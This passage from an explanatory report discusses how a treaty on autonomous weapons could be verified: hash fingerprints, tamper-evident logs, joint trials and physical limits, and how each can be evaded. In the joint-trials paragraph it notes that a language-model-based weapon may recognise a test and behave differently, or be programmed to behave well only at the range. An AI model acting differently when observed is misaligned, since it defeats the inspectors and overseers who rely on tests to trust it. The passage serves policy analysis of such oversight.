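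At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, that they could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Austria replied that another round of discussion would settle nothing. China welcomed the experts' report and asked for a next step acceptable to everyone, but did not commit to a treaty.

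Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). On 21 November the conference agreed to develop rules by 2028 but left open whether they would be binding. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, ABC News reported. Because decisions still need consensus, any state can block a clause on self-modification.

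Supporters of a treaty often cite the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states added to the same convention in 1995. The ICRC credits the ban with stopping those weapons before they came into wide use. It has no inspection system, so it is some evidence that a rule can work without one. But doctors can examine soldiers blinded by a laser, whereas outside observers may be unable to tell a drone that has rewritten its own limits from one that has made an ordinary mistake.

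### Why software is hard to inspect

Self-models would be harder to verify than missiles, which inspectors can count. The 2010 New START treaty let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. But two drones from the same production line can look identical and carry different self-models, and a technician can replace the software in minutes. The Geneva drafts don't provide for inspections. Under the December text, each state would carry out its own legal reviews and share its practices only if it wished. Türkiye said in September that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

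**Frozen software.** A hash is a short fingerprint, computed from a program of any size, that changes if anyone alters a single character. A government could give a treaty organisation the hash of its approved software without revealing the software. Inspectors would choose drones at random and compare the hash of each one's software with the approved hash. If the government had put different software on 50 of its 500 drones, a check of 20 would have about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one.

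The reliability of the fingerprint check depends on what inspectors can access. Unapproved software could be written to return the approved version's fingerprint. To rule this out, inspectors would have to read the memory chips directly, which would expose the program the fingerprint was supposed to protect. An adaptive controller's fingerprint also has to leave out the numbers that are meant to change in flight, and a cheat could hide a forbidden change among them. Finally, a match proves only that a drone is running the approved version, so every drone would pass even if that version could rewrite its own limits.

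Fingerprints would be more useful after an incident. If a drone hit a school, the drone's owner could show investigators the software and prove that it matched a fingerprint filed months earlier. The owner would have to reveal the program only then, and only to people it had agreed to trust. The owner would still need other evidence that the drone was running that version.

A treaty could require new tests after any material change, much as Directive 3000.09 does, and oblige governments to announce them. But a series of small changes can avoid the trigger. If the threshold is a rise of 5 percentage points in wrong identifications, ten updates that each add one point will add ten points without triggering a retest, unless testers compare each version with the last one they approved. Small changes also take more trials to detect. Testers need about 430 trials of each version to have an 80 per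 cent chance of detecting a rise in errors from 5 to 10 per cent, and about 8,000 for a rise from 5 to 6 per cent.

Some failures involve no change to the software. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe systems whose performance worsens after deployment. A drone may lose accuracy, for example, because the enemy has repainted its trucks. A rise in the share of targets that the drone declines to engage could reveal the problem, but only the drone's owner would see it, and in wartime the owner might prefer not to report it.

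A weapon could log every change to its limits. If each entry includes a cryptographic hash of the previous one, an entry altered later will no longer match the hash stored in the next. This doesn't stop someone from recording false entries in the first place, and a government could keep a second log for inspectors that omits forbidden changes. A loitering munition destroys its onboard log when it hits its target, so the record survives only if the munition has already transmitted a copy, which jamming may prevent. Even an honest government would be reluctant to hand over logs, because they show where its drones flew and what their sensors could see.

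Governments could hold joint trials, watching each other's weapons at a test range to confirm, for example, that a drone stops when it loses its link. A digital fingerprint of the software, taken at the trial, would tie the result to a particular version. But if the drone behaves correctly in 100 trials, observers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about 3 per cent of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 times, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A system built on a language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, especially with foreign observers present at a known range. Developers of a simpler weapon could program it to behave correctly only at the range's coordinates.

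Joint trials also give away military secrets. If observers learn that a drone holds fire when its confidence drops in smoke, they also learn that smoke can protect a convoy from it. The more a weapon's safety depends on its self-model, the more valuable this information is to an enemy, so the governments whose weapons have the strongest safeguards of this kind may have the most reason to refuse observers.

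With such limited access, governments might begin by exchanging information voluntarily. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Unal and Richard, 2024) suggests adapting confidence-building measures from other disarmament agreements. Two rivals with patrol drones along a border could tell each other how the drones respond to warning shots or to losing contact with their operators. Neither could confirm what the other said, but a commander who expected a drone to turn back after losing contact would be less likely to treat its sudden turn as the start of an attack.

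A treaty limit is easier to verify if it applies to a weapon's physical design rather than its software. A drone with a battery that lasts 40 minutes can't attack for two hours, whatever its software has learned about the drone. A munition with only a radar receiver can't home in on a person who isn't carrying a radar. Inspectors could check both without reading code, but they would have to return whenever the owner fitted a larger battery or a new sensor.
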